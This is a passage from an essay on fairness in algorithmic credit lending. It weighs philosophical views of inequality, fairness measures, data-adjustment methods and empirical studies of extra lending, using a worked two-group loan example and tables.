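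Even a lender that knew exactly who would repay could reinforce such a pattern, because it would approve fewer people from a disadvantaged group. The effect is usually larger with realistic predictions, because members of that group who would repay often resemble people who would not. In the two-group example, group B makes up 48% of the applicants who would repay but only 40% of those the lender approves.

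For Eidelson, it doesn't matter how the pattern began. Suppose group B is an ethnic minority that lost its savings in an earthquake two generations ago and whose members now live apart from everyone else and suffer from stigma. No one wronged them originally, so Hellman's principle gives the lender no clear reason to act on the effects of the earthquake, but Eidelson's argument applies in full. If group B is just young people, neither argument has much force, since nobody has wronged them and they will soon leave the group.

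Eidelson's view also doesn't require a lender or regulator to trace the cause of each applicant's risk. They can ask instead whether a different rule would weaken the pattern. But the argument then depends on the effects of the extra loans. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria to reach more Black applicants, many of whom then default and lose their homes. If this leaves them worse off and strengthens the pattern overall, Eidelson's argument favours the original criteria, even though they produce a larger gap in approvals.

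Eidelson's account also implies that Darnell has no special complaint of his own. The law should protect people like him because their success helps break up a harmful pattern, and it can leave out others who are just as badly off. Many people will feel that this misses what is wrong with his situation, which is that employers mistreated him and he is still worse off because of it. Eidelson's argument is the stronger basis for a policy, but Hellman's is closer to what a refused applicant might say.

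On a narrower view of fairness, none of this is a fault in the lender's procedure. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates procedural fairness from distributive justice and argues that a single formal criterion, equal predictive values across groups, settles whether a procedure discriminates. The distinction helps identify whether a complaint is about procedure or distribution, and Eidelson would agree that the trouble with patterned inequality has little to do with judging individuals fairly. But the distinction doesn't show that lenders may ignore distributive justice.

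### Predicting from a world without discrimination

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) propose changing the data instead. They estimate what applicants' records would look like in an imagined fair world, where traits such as race have no effect on repayment, either directly or through things like income and debt. They then train a model on those records.

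The researchers first draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. For a loan, arrows might run from race to debt and from debt to repayment. The researchers then adjust everything that race affects, including outcomes such as repayment. If a Black applicant has less debt than 70% of Black applicants, the method replaces that debt with an amount lower than that of 70% of White applicants. This keeps each person's rank within their group, much as Roemer does when comparing people's efforts.

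In the imagined world, both groups repay at the same rate, so a lender could satisfy all the main fairness measures at once. Leininger and colleagues tested this on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, in which lenders had approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. A model trained on the original data had gaps of about 11 to 19 percentage points on four fairness measures. After the researchers adjusted the data, no gap was larger than 2.5 points.

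Accuracy hardly changed. The model ranked a randomly chosen approved application above a randomly chosen refused one 71.6% of the time with the original data and a little over 71% of the time with the adjusted data. However, the researchers measured the second figure against adjusted outcomes. In both cases, the outcome was whether a lender had approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. The test therefore shows that the method can remove gaps from data, but not how many of the extra borrowers would have repaid.

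In the two-group example, adjusting group B's records to match group A's puts 600 of its members in the 95% band, 300 in the 85% band and 100 in the 70% band. The lender now approves 900 people in each group and expects to earn $1,050,000. But 300 of the people it has approved in group B really have a 70% chance of repaying, and the others are no safer than before. Its actual expected profit is $675,000, the same as if it had equalized approval rates in the ordinary way, so the lender still faces a trade-off between fairness and profit that the model no longer shows.

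Leininger and colleagues would answer that the original data are the wrong standard because they contain the effects of discrimination. That is a reasonable argument about what applicants deserve, but a lender must still keep a second set of predictions about the actual world to work out how much money it needs to cover defaults.

### How much of the difference did injustice cause?

Leininger and colleagues say that removing every effect of race is justified if differences between groups come entirely from historical discrimination and faulty data collection. If injustice caused only part of the difference, someone has to estimate how much. Suppose that without discrimination group B would have had 450 people in the top band, 300 in the middle and 250 at the bottom. With the data adjusted to match, the lender approves 750 people in group B instead of 900, which closes half the approval gap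 and costs $75,000 instead of $150,000.

Hellman's principle requires only a good reason to believe that injustice made an applicant riskier, but to adjust the data, a lender has to know every important causal path from race to repayment and how strong each one is. Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well if the causal graph is wrong, and that a hidden common cause can make it impossible to draw a correct graph from the recorded data. Their Wisconsin model included the size and purpose of the loan and the applicant's debts, age and gender, but not income or credit score.

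They also mention a version that leaves some effects of a protected characteristic in place because society considers them fair. For instance, women might earn less on average partly because more of them work part-time. Some people would call that a free choice, while others would blame unequal expectations about childcare. A graph can include the path from sex to working hours to pay, but data can't show whether that path is fair.

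Some philosophers doubt that the question makes sense for race. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that society partly constructs categories such as race and sex. If being Black in the United States partly consists in having a certain social position, there may be no clear answer to what a Black applicant's finances would be without the effects of race. Naftali Weinberger replies that researchers can instead study the effects of signals of race. In Darnell's case, they could send employers applications that differ only in the name. This would measure how employers respond to the name, but not how race has affected the rest of his life. Hellman's argument needs only the weaker claim that injustice causes the link between sex and income, not that being female does.

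### Preserving bias or changing it

Leininger and colleagues connect the imagined world to a distinction that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made in 2021 between preserving existing bias and transforming it. Wachter and her co-authors argue that fair treatment requires decision-makers to offset historical inequalities.

One way to classify a fairness measure is to ask whether a lender that could perfectly predict who will repay would satisfy it. Such a lender would satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. These measures are bias-preserving, because a lender can fully meet them without offsetting the difference in repayment between the groups. A lender with perfect predictions would not satisfy equal approval rates, a bias-transforming measure that requires lenders to offset that difference.

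These names can be misleading when predictions are imperfect. With its actual predictions, the lender would have to make about 308 extra loans in group B's bottom band to satisfy equal opportunity, the supposedly bias-preserving measure. That is slightly more than the 300 needed for equal approval rates. The correction it requires would shrink as predictions improved, until only the 7.5-point difference in actual repayment was left.

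Calling the remaining difference "bias" also implies that it is unjust, so a lender needs some view of why group B is riskier before treating bias preservation as a fault.

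## Do riskier borrowers gain when lenders approve more of them?

Eidelson's case for breaking up patterned inequality fails if the extra loans leave borrowers worse off. The case for accepting the lender's $150,000 loss in the two-group example also depends on borrowers gaining more than that. Besides the new borrowers, extra lending can affect other borrowers and, over the years, a whole group.

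### Two break-even points

A repaid loan usually improves a borrower's credit record, and a default damages it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) built a simple model of this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their simulations, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 points after a default. A refused applicant's score stays the same. If p is the chance of repaying, the average change in a borrower's score is 75p − 150(1 − p), or 225p − 150. This is zero when p is two-thirds, so the borrower's break-even point is about 66.7%.

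The lender in the two-group example breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%, because each default loses four times what a repaid loan earns. Liu and colleagues used the same ratio in one of their simulations.

| Chance of repaying | Average change in the borrower's score | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +63.8 | $750 |
| 85% | +41.3 | $250 |
| 80% | +30.0 | $0 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −$500 |
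| 66.7% | 0 | −$667 |
| 60% | −15.0 | −$1,000 |

When the chance of repayment is above 80%, borrower and lender both gain on average. Below 66.7%, both lose, and a refusal spares the average applicant some harm. In between, their interests conflict because the loan helps the borrower on average but loses the lender money. Group B's bottom band, with a 70% chance of repaying, falls in this range.

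The average gain at 70% is small, but individual outcomes vary widely. If the lender approves 300 people from the bottom band, 210 gain 75 points and 90 lose 150. Someone who cares most about the worst outcomes could reasonably think these loans do more harm than good.

The result also depends on the size of the penalty for default, which Liu and colleagues assumed rather than measured. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 200 points, borrowers in the 70% band would lose 7.5 points on average. If it lowered the score by 300, the borrower's break-even point would be 80%, the same as the lender's, and their interests would not conflict. The comparison depends, too, on what happens to people the lender turns away. In most of their simulations, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. With the original figures for repayment and default, a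 loan would then be better than a refusal for anyone with more than a 44.4% chance of repaying.

### How a fairness rule can hurt the group it favours

With a single 80% cutoff, the average score rises by 50.6 points in group A and 31.5 points in group B, assuming that refused applicants' scores don't change. Ordinary lending therefore widens the gap between the groups. If the lender equalizes approval rates by making 300 extra loans in group B's bottom band, the group's average gain increases only slightly, to 33.8 points.

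If those 300 people were riskier, group B would do worse with the rule than without it. With a 60% chance of repaying, they would reduce the group's average gain to 27 points, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. If they had less than a 20% chance, the group's average score would fall, which the researchers call active harm.

A lender that must equalize approval rates will choose the cheapest way to do it, so the smaller the disadvantaged group, the more likely the lender is to give it too many loans. In the two-group example, refusing group A's middle band costs $75,000, which is cheaper than lending more to group B's 1,000 members. If group B had only 100 members, the extra loans would cost $15,000, and the lender would make them instead.

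Liu and colleagues tested this on the 2003 American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues also used, in a population that was 18% Black and 82% White. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score, while the equal opportunity measure led to about the same expected change as profit-seeking. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither rule lowered the group's average score. At that ratio, a lender needs about a 91% chance of repayment, so it turns away many more people who would benefit from a loan.

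The equal opportunity measure isn't always the safer rule, because it can reduce lending to the group with the lower approval rate. Suppose half of a small group has a 95% chance of repaying and the other half has a 10% chance. If the lender approves only the first half, it approves 90% of the group's would-be repayers. In a larger group, it might approve 60% of applicants and only 66% of would-be repayers. The cheapest way to equalize the share of would-be repayers approved in each group could be to refuse some of the small group's safest members.

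Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which a lender decides how much profit to give up and uses that amount to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible. With a budget of $100,000, the lender in the example could make 200 loans in group B's bottom band. It would never lend to anyone below the borrower's break-even point, however large the remaining gap in approvals. This is difficult to apply because someone has to know where that point is.

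### Approving applicants at random in South Africa

Comparing borrowers with people the lender refused is a poor way to measure the effect of a loan, because the two groups differed to begin with. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman 2008) avoided this problem through an experiment with a South African company that made small, expensive loans to working people. The median loan in the experiment was $127, about 40% of a typical borrower's monthly income. Nearly all the loans ran for four months at an annual rate of 200%.

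In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches divided the new applicants they rejected into clearly bad risks and marginal cases. A computer then chose 325 of the 787 marginal applicants at random for the officers to approve. The officers did not always comply, partly because their pay gave them reason to be cautious. Of the chosen applicants, 53% got a loan, compared with 2% of the other 462.

Karlan and Zinman compared all 325 chosen applicants with all 462 others, whether or not they borrowed, so that the officers' choices would not bias the results. Six to twelve months later, the chosen applicants had higher incomes, were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, and were 5.8 points less likely to report hunger in their household. The effects on those who borrowed were probably about twice as large.

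The main benefit seems to have come from keeping a job. Everyone in the experiment was employed at the start, and transport was one of the most common uses of loans, so the money may have helped people get to work after an unexpected expense. But the chosen applicants did worse on a combined measure of stress and depression, although J-PAL, a research centre that studies anti-poverty programmes, reports that symptoms of depression fell among men.

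After two years, the chosen applicants were 6.7 percentage points more likely to have a credit score, and those with scores did not have lower ones. This counts against critics' worry that expensive loans help at first but then trap people in debt, so that they borrow again and again until they default. But credit scores were a poor guide to how people were doing. Among applicants who had one, a higher score went with slightly worse survey results (a correlation of −0.10). This is a reason not to treat the points in Liu's model as a measure of well-being.

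The experiment is strong evidence that loans can help people whom a lender would normally refuse. It is weaker evidence for correcting a risk-based inequality, because the extra loans were apparently profitable, though much less so than the company's ordinary ones. The company's managers had suspected that their branches were too strict. High interest also lowers the repayment rate a lender needs to break even. A $1,000 loan from this company earned $470 if the borrower repaid, so the company would break even if about 68% of borrowers repaid, ignoring its running costs and assuming that defaulters paid nothing back. The applicants in the experiment were therefore probably in the range where both sides gain, unlike group B's bottom band.

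### Other expensive loans

Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (2009) reports a similar experiment with small businesses in Manila, but the results were harder to interpret. They found some evidence that profits rose, but apparently because owners got rid of unproductive workers. Borrowers' households worked less, put more into education and cut back on formal insurance.

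Research on American payday loans, which borrowers usually have to repay within weeks, is divided. Brian Melzer found that access to these loans made it harder for families to pay their rent, mortgages and utility bills. Paige Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman compared applicants who fell just above and just below a payday lender's cutoff, and found more bankruptcies among those who got loans. But Adair Morse found that after natural disasters in California, communities with payday lenders had fewer foreclosures.

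These findings may be compatible. A loan that covers a temporary emergency can save a job or a home worth far more than the interest. But if someone's regular income doesn't cover their bills, the same loan adds another bill. Two applicants with the same chance of repaying could gain very different amounts, and a lender that knows only their credit risk can't tell which one the loan would help.

### American banks and the Community Reinvestment Act

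The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages American banks to serve people and neighbourhoods with low and moderate incomes. Regulators review each bank's record, and banks that pass can open branches and merge with other banks, as UCLA Anderson Review's *Rise of Nonbank Lenders Undermines Community Reinvestment Act Effectiveness* explains. The act is a mild form of correction because it considers income instead of race and doesn't require equal approval rates.

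In 2003, the government redrew metropolitan boundaries, changing which banks regulators assessed in some neighbourhoods. Ringo (2023), in *Mortgage Lending, Default, and the Community Reinvestment Act*, found that mortgage lending rose by about 2% in a typical neighbourhood when regulators assessed one more bank there. Low-income borrowers were especially likely to benefit. The extra loans were riskier than average because the borrowers had lower incomes, but the risk at any given income hardly changed.

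Banks may also take more risks when an examination is near. Agarwal, Benmelech and colleagues (2012), in *Did the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) Lead to Risky Lending?*, compared banks facing an examination with other banks lending in the same neighbourhood in the same month. In the six quarters around an examination, the examined banks lent about 5% more, and their loans defaulted about 15% more often.

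If the additional loans caused the whole 15% rise in the default rate, they must have defaulted about four times as often as ordinary ones. For every 100 loans a bank would normally make, it made 105. If the default rate rose from 5% to 5.75%, the number of defaults would rise from 5 to about 6, so the five additional loans would account for about one default. Their borrowers would still have a 79% chance of repaying, which is above the borrower's break-even point in Liu's model. That point may be too low for mortgages, though, because a borrower who defaults can lose a home as well as a good credit score.

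The two studies are compatible. Ringo studied a lasting change in the set of banks that regulators assessed, while Agarwal and colleagues studied the months around an examination, when a bank might rush to improve its record. They also found the strongest effects when private investors were eagerly buying mortgages, which may have made banks worry less about defaults.

Research suggests that the Community Reinvestment Act has had a limited effect on access to credit. *Does the Community Reinvestment Act Increase Small Business Lending* (Kim, Lee and Earle, 2021) found that the number of small business loans rose by 3 to 4% in neighbourhoods that became eligible. But *FRBNY Finds Insignificant Impact of CRA for Borrowers* (Manas, 2023) reports that a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study found little effect on how much households borrowed. This may be because some people who got loans from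 banks would otherwise have got them elsewhere. UCLA Anderson Review reports that banks have also been pulling out of the neighbourhoods the act is meant to help, as non-bank lenders have grown.

CLPHA, an association of American public housing authorities, describes a study that found more loans but worse financial services in neighbourhoods the act targets. The study judged quality by complaints to the federal consumer regulator. For comparison, a 2% increase in lending to group B would mean 12 more loans and raise its approval rate from 60% to 61.2%. Evidence about such a small change cannot show what would happen if lenders closed a 30-point gap.

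### Who lost when Chile erased its default records

In 2012, Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of its adults. The government wanted to help people with bad records borrow again. Andres Liberman, Christopher Neilson and colleagues studied the results in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2018).

Lenders that cannot see old defaults must judge people by the information that remains. Suppose 500 people have low incomes and short credit histories. Of these, 300 have never defaulted and have an 84% chance of repaying, while 200 have defaulted and have a 70% chance. A lender with an 80% cutoff approves only the first 300. If the default records are removed, all 500 look the same to the lender, with an average repayment chance of 78.4%. The lender then refuses everyone, so removing the records takes loans away from the 300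 without helping the 200 who defaulted.

In Chile, some of the people whose records were erased gained. Liberman and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how the missing information changed the costs lenders would expect from each borrower. Borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who now looked cheaper to lend to and fell by 6.4% among those who now looked more expensive. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Expected costs rose and fell most for poorer people with short credit histories. Many of the people who lost out therefore resembled those the policy was meant to help, except that they had never defaulted.

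Zimmerman, one of the researchers, told Chicago Booth Review that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help" (*Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*). They often do, but not always. In the earlier example of the American seven-year rule, everyone got a loan once the old defaults disappeared.

A smaller change in the United States had similar effects. In 2017, credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from people's credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Their credit limits and card debt both rose by 6%. Among people who had never had a record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where records had been common.

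These objections to hiding information don't apply in the same way to a lower cutoff. If a lender lowers its cutoff for group B, other borrowers may have to help pay for the extra defaults, but the lender can still tell safe applicants from risky ones, so it has no reason to refuse the safe ones.

### Does one correction last?

If an extra loan makes someone a safer borrower, the lender could eventually profit from it. Suppose an applicant has a 79% chance of repaying, so the lender expects to lose $50. If repaying would raise that chance to 85%, a second loan would bring an expected profit of $250. The lender would make the second loan only if the first were repaid, so the prospect of making it is worth 0.79 × $250, or about $198, which more than covers the $50 loss.

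Valdrighi and colleagues show that this can happen for applicants just below the cutoff whenever repayment makes people safer. In their simulation with the 75-point gain and 150-point loss, small reductions in the cutoff for Black applicants were a poor choice because some larger reduction was at least as good for both the lender and the applicants, and better for one of them. But the comparison covers only the lender's results after scores have changed, so it leaves out losses on the first loans.

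The losses in group B's bottom band are too large to recover this way. The lender expects to lose $500 on each loan, and a single further loan would make up for it only if repaying the first raised the borrower's chance of repaying the next from 70% to more than 94%. The lender would also have to keep the customer, who might use an improved credit score to borrow from a rival.

A single round of extra loans may not change who qualifies. Suppose each repaid loan raises a person's chance of repaying the next one by 2 percentage points, and each default lowers it by 4. After 300 loans in the bottom band, 210 people have a 72% chance and 90 have a 66% chance. All 300 are still below the cutoff, so the lender will refuse them again if it returns to its old policy. Someone would need five repayments in a row to reach 80%, and only about 22% of the group, or 66 people, would do that.

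Zhang and Hosoi (2024) model lending over many rounds in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*. Approved borrowers become safer when they pay on time and riskier when they pay late, while the risk of refused applicants stays the same. If one group is safer than the other throughout the range, no single cutoff narrows the gap between their average chances of repaying. In the long run, people either become certain to repay or fall below the cutoff and stay there.

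In the two-group example, equal access is not enough to keep the gap between the groups from widening. If the lender approved all 2,000 applicants, average scores would rise by 51.4 points in group A and 34.5 points in group B, because fewer people in group B would repay. The lender could prevent this by limiting group A's gains, but that would be levelling down again.

Zhang and Hosoi therefore also consider a smaller score penalty for a late payment. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, and the lender still approved everyone, average scores would rise by 59.3 points in group A and 48 points in group B. The gap would grow by about 11 points instead of 17, and both groups would be better off. The borrower's break-even point would also fall from 66.7% to 50%. Lowering the penalty would not require knowing which group an applicant belonged to.

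They tested the idea in a simulation that combined 2021 mortgage applications from Massachusetts with payment records from Fannie Mae. When late payments did more harm than timely payments did good, a large cut in the penalty for everyone worked best. The simulation is clearly limited because it predicts late payments instead of defaults, uses only a few facts about each loan, and assumes that people who are refused loans never improve their finances in other ways. The last assumption makes inequality look more permanent than it probably is.

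How the penalty is reduced also matters. Zhang and Hosoi suggest a smaller drop in credit scores after one late payment, or wider access to forbearance, which lets borrowers pause their mortgage payments during a crisis. If late payments predict default, softening their effect on scores hides useful information, and some careful borrowers could lose out as they did in Chile. Forbearance can prevent the default itself. Zhang and Hosoi cite evidence that it helped families who lost work during the COVID-19 pandemic keep some cash in reserve, and that many borrowers who used it had low incomes or belonged to minority groups.

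## Must each lender define acceptable inequality for each use?

Extra lending can help one kind of borrower and harm another, so a rule that suits small emergency loans may be wrong for mortgages. Michelle Seng Ah Lee, Luciano Floridi and Jatinder Singh think fairness itself varies in a similar way. They argue that no formula separates acceptable inequalities from unacceptable ones everywhere, and that whoever uses a model has to draw the line for each use. Their argument has three premises:

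1. Anyone who adopts a statistical measure of fairness thereby accepts some inequalities and rejects others.
2. Three general tests for telling them apart, which look at protected characteristics, at effort and at the source of the inequality, all fail.
3. Which inequalities are acceptable depends on what the decision is for.

They conclude that the decision-maker must state, for each use, which inequalities affect the outcome, which of them to keep and which to correct.

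### What each measure takes for granted

The first premise draws on Friedler and colleagues, who showed that a method can guarantee fair results only if certain assumptions about the data hold. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that records accurately reflect the traits that matter, so a lender can treat similar people similarly by comparing their records. The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups do not differ in those traits, so a gap in their records must be a distortion, which equal approval rates correct. A method that suits one assumption gives unfair results under the other.

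Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, matches measures to beliefs about why groups differ. Taken together, the two papers suggest these assumptions:

| Measure | Assumption about the difference between groups |
|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | The groups are really alike, or unjust structures explain why they differ |
| Equal error rates, as in equalized odds | Unjust structures explain much of the difference |
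| Calibration | People's own choices, or some other harmless cause, explain the difference |
| The same decision for people with similar records | The records are accurate, and the differences in them are fair |
| The same decision for people with similar records, after an adjustment for one group | Unjust structures made that group's records worse |

Binns illustrates the adjustment with college admissions. If adversity lowers one group's entrance exam scores by an average of 100 points, a college can treat a score of 1,500 from that group like a 1,600 from the other. A lender could adjust its estimates of repayment in the same way.

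Friedler and colleagues point out that "we're all equal" can mean two things. Someone may believe that the groups are alike and the data are wrong. Or they may accept that the groups differ but think the decision should ignore the difference, for instance because it comes from bad schools. Both beliefs lead to the same measure. But if the lender in the two-group example approved everyone in group B's bottom band and 70% repaid, the result would confirm its records and refute only the first belief.

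The matches are looser than they appear in the table. Heidari and colleagues derive equalized odds from the assumption that applicants are fully responsible for whether they would repay, while Binns associates equal error rates with structural injustice. A lender might also want calibrated predictions to know how much money to set aside for defaults, whatever it thinks of the employers who underpaid group B. So we can't tell from a measure why its user accepts an inequality. But anyone who judges loans by a measure does accept some inequality, which is enough for the first premise. For example, with perfect predictions, the equal opportunity measure would allow the 7.5-point approval gap between groups A and B, while requiring equal approval rates would not.

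### Protected characteristics, effort and source

Fairness toolkits, which are software packages for checking models, usually compare groups by race, sex or another protected characteristic. But a gap between such groups is sometimes appropriate. Ignoring sex when testing for ovarian cancer, for example, would not make the testing fairer. If men earn more than women and a lender sets credit limits by income, men will get higher limits. Knowing that sex is a protected characteristic doesn't settle whether that gap is acceptable. Comparing only protected groups can also miss gaps between rich and poor applicants.

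Lee, Floridi and Singh argue that separating effort from circumstance fails too, because people choose from such different options that nobody can do it cleanly.

The source of the inequality also matters. Binns imagines a bank whose records show women repaying less reliably than men. The bank finds that its clerks gave men more time to pay, and that women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. It treats both as unjust and adjusts for them together, but only the expenses make a woman riskier to lend to. The clerks' strictness makes her record look worse than that of a man with the same finances. Correcting for that strictness would improve the bank's predictions, while ignoring the expenses would cost it money.

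In real mortgage markets the causes are harder to separate. Lee and Floridi (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*, list reasons why lenders may overestimate Black applicants' risk, such as a shortage of past loans in neighbourhoods where lenders seldom advertised. They also suggest that lenders may underestimate this risk if employers tend to lay off Black workers first, because a Black applicant's current income will then look more secure than it is.

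A lender that counts the type of loan against an applicant may be measuring risk, repeating the effect of earlier steering toward that type of loan, or both. Loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency, usually cost more, and a paired test found that lenders more often encouraged minority borrowers to consider them. In Lee and Floridi's data, an otherwise typical applicant had a 36% chance of being Black if the loan was FHA-insured and a 19% chance if it was not. Lenders were also less likely to approve FHA-insured loans.

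These examples show that the source of a gap is hard to establish, and it remains hard when a lender considers one product at a time. If nobody can tell how much of group B's risk comes from discrimination, the lender can't say how much of it to correct on that ground. Yet Lee, Floridi and Singh want decision-makers to say which inequalities they are correcting. They could reply that a lender can compare the results of different policies without knowing every cause, and their procedure relies heavily on such comparisons.

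The third premise also supports less than it seems to, because the need to look at each use is compatible with a single principle that covers them all. For example, a principle of doing whatever most helps the worst-off people can require different rules for mortgages and store cards, because the two products affect those people differently.

### Should developers share in the judgement?

Heidari and colleagues say that deciding what people should be held responsible for is arguably outside computer scientists' expertise. Lee, Floridi and Singh object that developers can't leave the question entirely to others, because their work depends on the answer. Developers help choose what the model predicts, which records it uses and how to measure its success.

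*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) describes a healthcare model that was supposed to identify patients with severe needs but predicted spending on their care instead, because spending is easy to measure. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so the model put them at a disadvantage. A lender faces a similar choice when it decides whether a missed phone bill counts as a default. Developers may make this choice for convenience, and a manager who sees only the finished model may never find out.

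This is a good reason to include developers in the discussion. But knowing that a phone bill will change the model's results doesn't make someone an authority on whether it should count against a poor applicant. Heidari and colleagues could agree that developers should be included and still want other people to make that decision.

### Key Ethics Indicators

Lee, Floridi and Singh propose a procedure that uses what they call Key Ethics Indicators. These are measures, chosen for one use of a model, of how far it meets the decision-maker's stated ethical aims. The name echoes the key performance indicators that companies use to track their business goals. The procedure has six steps:

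1. Define success. A lender might want to avoid loans that people can't afford, reach more disadvantaged borrowers and protect applicants' privacy.
2. Identify the inequalities that affect the outcome, such as differences in income or education, and decide which are relevant to the loan.
3. Look for biases that the data or the model add, for example because the lender advertised in only some neighbourhoods.
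4. Decide how to deal with them. The best remedy may be to change the advertising and leave the model alone.
5. Turn the aims into numbers, build several models and compare the results.
6. Choose the model that best fits the decision-maker's priorities, and give reasons for the choice.

Suppose the lender in the two-group example picks two indicators, its expected profit and the number of people it refuses in group B. It then compares five policies:

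| Policy | Expected profit | People refused in group B | Approval gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% cutoff for everyone | $825,000 | 400 | 30 |
| The same, but also refuse group A's middle band | $750,000 | 400 | 0 |
| The same, but also approve 300 people from group B's bottom band | $675,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 70% cutoff for everyone | $575,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% cutoff, with records that split group B's bottom band | $925,000 | 200 | 10 |

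Three of the policies satisfy equal approval rates, so the lender can't use that criterion to choose among them. The indicators show that the second policy levels down, because it lowers profit and still leaves 400 people in group B without a loan. They also show that better records outperform the ordinary cutoff on both measures, at least if the records cost less than $100,000 to collect.

The procedure is less helpful with the choices that remain. Approving 300 more people in group B under the old records costs $500 per loan, and the table doesn't show whether that is worth paying. In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) objects that the sixth step has this problem, since Lee, Floridi and Singh survey many philosophical views about equality and welfare but don't explain how to weigh them against each other. Two lenders could follow every step honestly and choose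 opposite policies. Defenders of the procedure can say that both lenders would at least have to admit what they were giving up.

### Five algorithms and 100,000 mortgage applications

Lee and Floridi had already tried out the comparison of models on American mortgages. They took reports from 2011 under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act and drew a random sample of 50,000 approved and 50,000 denied applications from Black and non-Hispanic White people. Lenders had approved 52% of the White applicants in the sample and 29% of the Black applicants. (In the full data, lenders approved about three-quarters of all applications.)

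They trained five common algorithms to predict whether an application had succeeded:

- Logistic regression adds up weighted facts about an application.
- A decision tree puts it through a series of questions.
- A random forest combines many such trees.
- Naive Bayes treats each fact as a separate piece of evidence.
- The nearest-neighbours method copies what happened to the five most similar applications.

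The algorithms saw income, loan size, loan type and facts about the neighbourhood, but not race, sex or the neighbourhood's minority population.

Lee and Floridi's first indicator was financial inclusion. They imagined a lender with $1 billion that uses an algorithm to rank applicants by their predicted chance of repaying and lends until the money runs out. They estimated the expected value of its loans by multiplying the amount lent by the algorithm's accuracy. Their second indicator was the share of Black applicants whom the algorithm would deny.

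Random forest did better than naive Bayes on both indicators. Its expected loan value was $55.27 million higher, equivalent to 368 median-sized loans, and its denial rate for Black applicants was 10.7 percentage points lower. A lender that cares only about these two indicators has no reason to choose naive Bayes.

The choice between the decision tree and logistic regression was less clear. The decision tree added $15.6 million in expected loan value, or about 103 median loans, but its denial rate for Black applicants was 3.8 percentage points higher. Lee and Floridi leave the lender to choose according to its values.

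They also ran the algorithms again with race included. This changed the results less than switching algorithms did, probably because the other data already revealed a good deal about an applicant's race. A lender that only removes race from its data may therefore overlook a more important decision, the choice of model.

### What the two indicators measured

The mortgage reports don't show who repaid, so Lee and Floridi assumed that every approved applicant would repay in full and every denied applicant would default. "Accuracy" in the study therefore means agreement with past lenders' decisions, including any that were prejudiced or mistaken.

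The two-group example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the past lender was prejudiced and refused the 300 people in group B's middle band, who have an 85% chance of repaying. An algorithm that copies this lender has perfect accuracy by the study's standard. One that uses an 80% cutoff for everyone would earn $75,000 more, but its decisions differ from the past lender's for 300 of the 2,000 applicants, so its accuracy is 85%. With $1 billion to lend, Lee and Floridi's method would value the fairer and more profitable algorithm at $150 million less.

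The expected loan value is also an odd measure of inclusion. The imaginary lender lends $1 billion whichever algorithm it uses, so the indicator is accuracy multiplied by $1 billion. The decision tree's $15.6 million advantage reflects accuracy about 1.6 percentage points higher. Under the study's assumptions, this is extra money that the lender gets back and could lend again. The indicator doesn't count the people who got a loan under one algorithm but not the other.

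The two figures can't be combined to show what the lender gains from each additional denial, because they cover different people. The $15.6 million assumes a budget of $1 billion, which pays for fewer than 7,000 loans of the median size. The denial rate covers every Black applicant in the sample, as though the lender had no budget limit. There were about 9,350 of them, so a difference of 3.8 percentage points is roughly 355 people. Dividing $15.6 million by 355 gives about $44,000 per additional denial, but most of the 355 would probably have ranked too low to get any of the $1 billion under either algorithm.

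Random forest's lower denial rate comes from counting denials, so it doesn't depend on the assumption about repayment, but its advantage in loan value does. Lee and Floridi say that they meant to demonstrate a method, not to draw conclusions about discrimination, and that better data would let others drop some of the assumptions. A real lender could at least check the repayment records of people it had approved.

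The study also leaves out much of what the three-author argument requires. Its indicators don't distinguish denied Black applicants who would have repaid from those who would have defaulted, or those whose risk came from discrimination from those whose risk had other causes. A lender could use these results to choose a model without saying which inequalities it considered acceptable.

### Choosing measures from a theory of justice

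Buijsman thinks that decision-makers need a theory to tell them which trade-off to accept. Michele Loi and Markus Christen propose combining several theories by scoring each algorithm on six moral principles and weighting the scores by how likely each principle is to be true. Suppose there are only two principles, and one algorithm scores −100 for avoiding discrimination and 0 for total benefit, while another scores −50 and −30. The second algorithm has the higher weighted score if the principle against discrimination has more than a 37.5% chance of being true. Few people could confidently say whether the chance is that high, and Buijsman doubts that choosing weights for abstract principles is easier than choosing between algorithms.

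Buijsman works from Rawls instead. For access to jobs, education and other positions, Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity supports measures close to equal approval rates. For most other decisions, including loans, Buijsman applies the difference principle and recommends whatever makes the worst-off people as well off as possible in absolute terms. Rawls wrote about the basic structure of society, but Buijsman argues that a society can't live up to these principles if only its government follows them.

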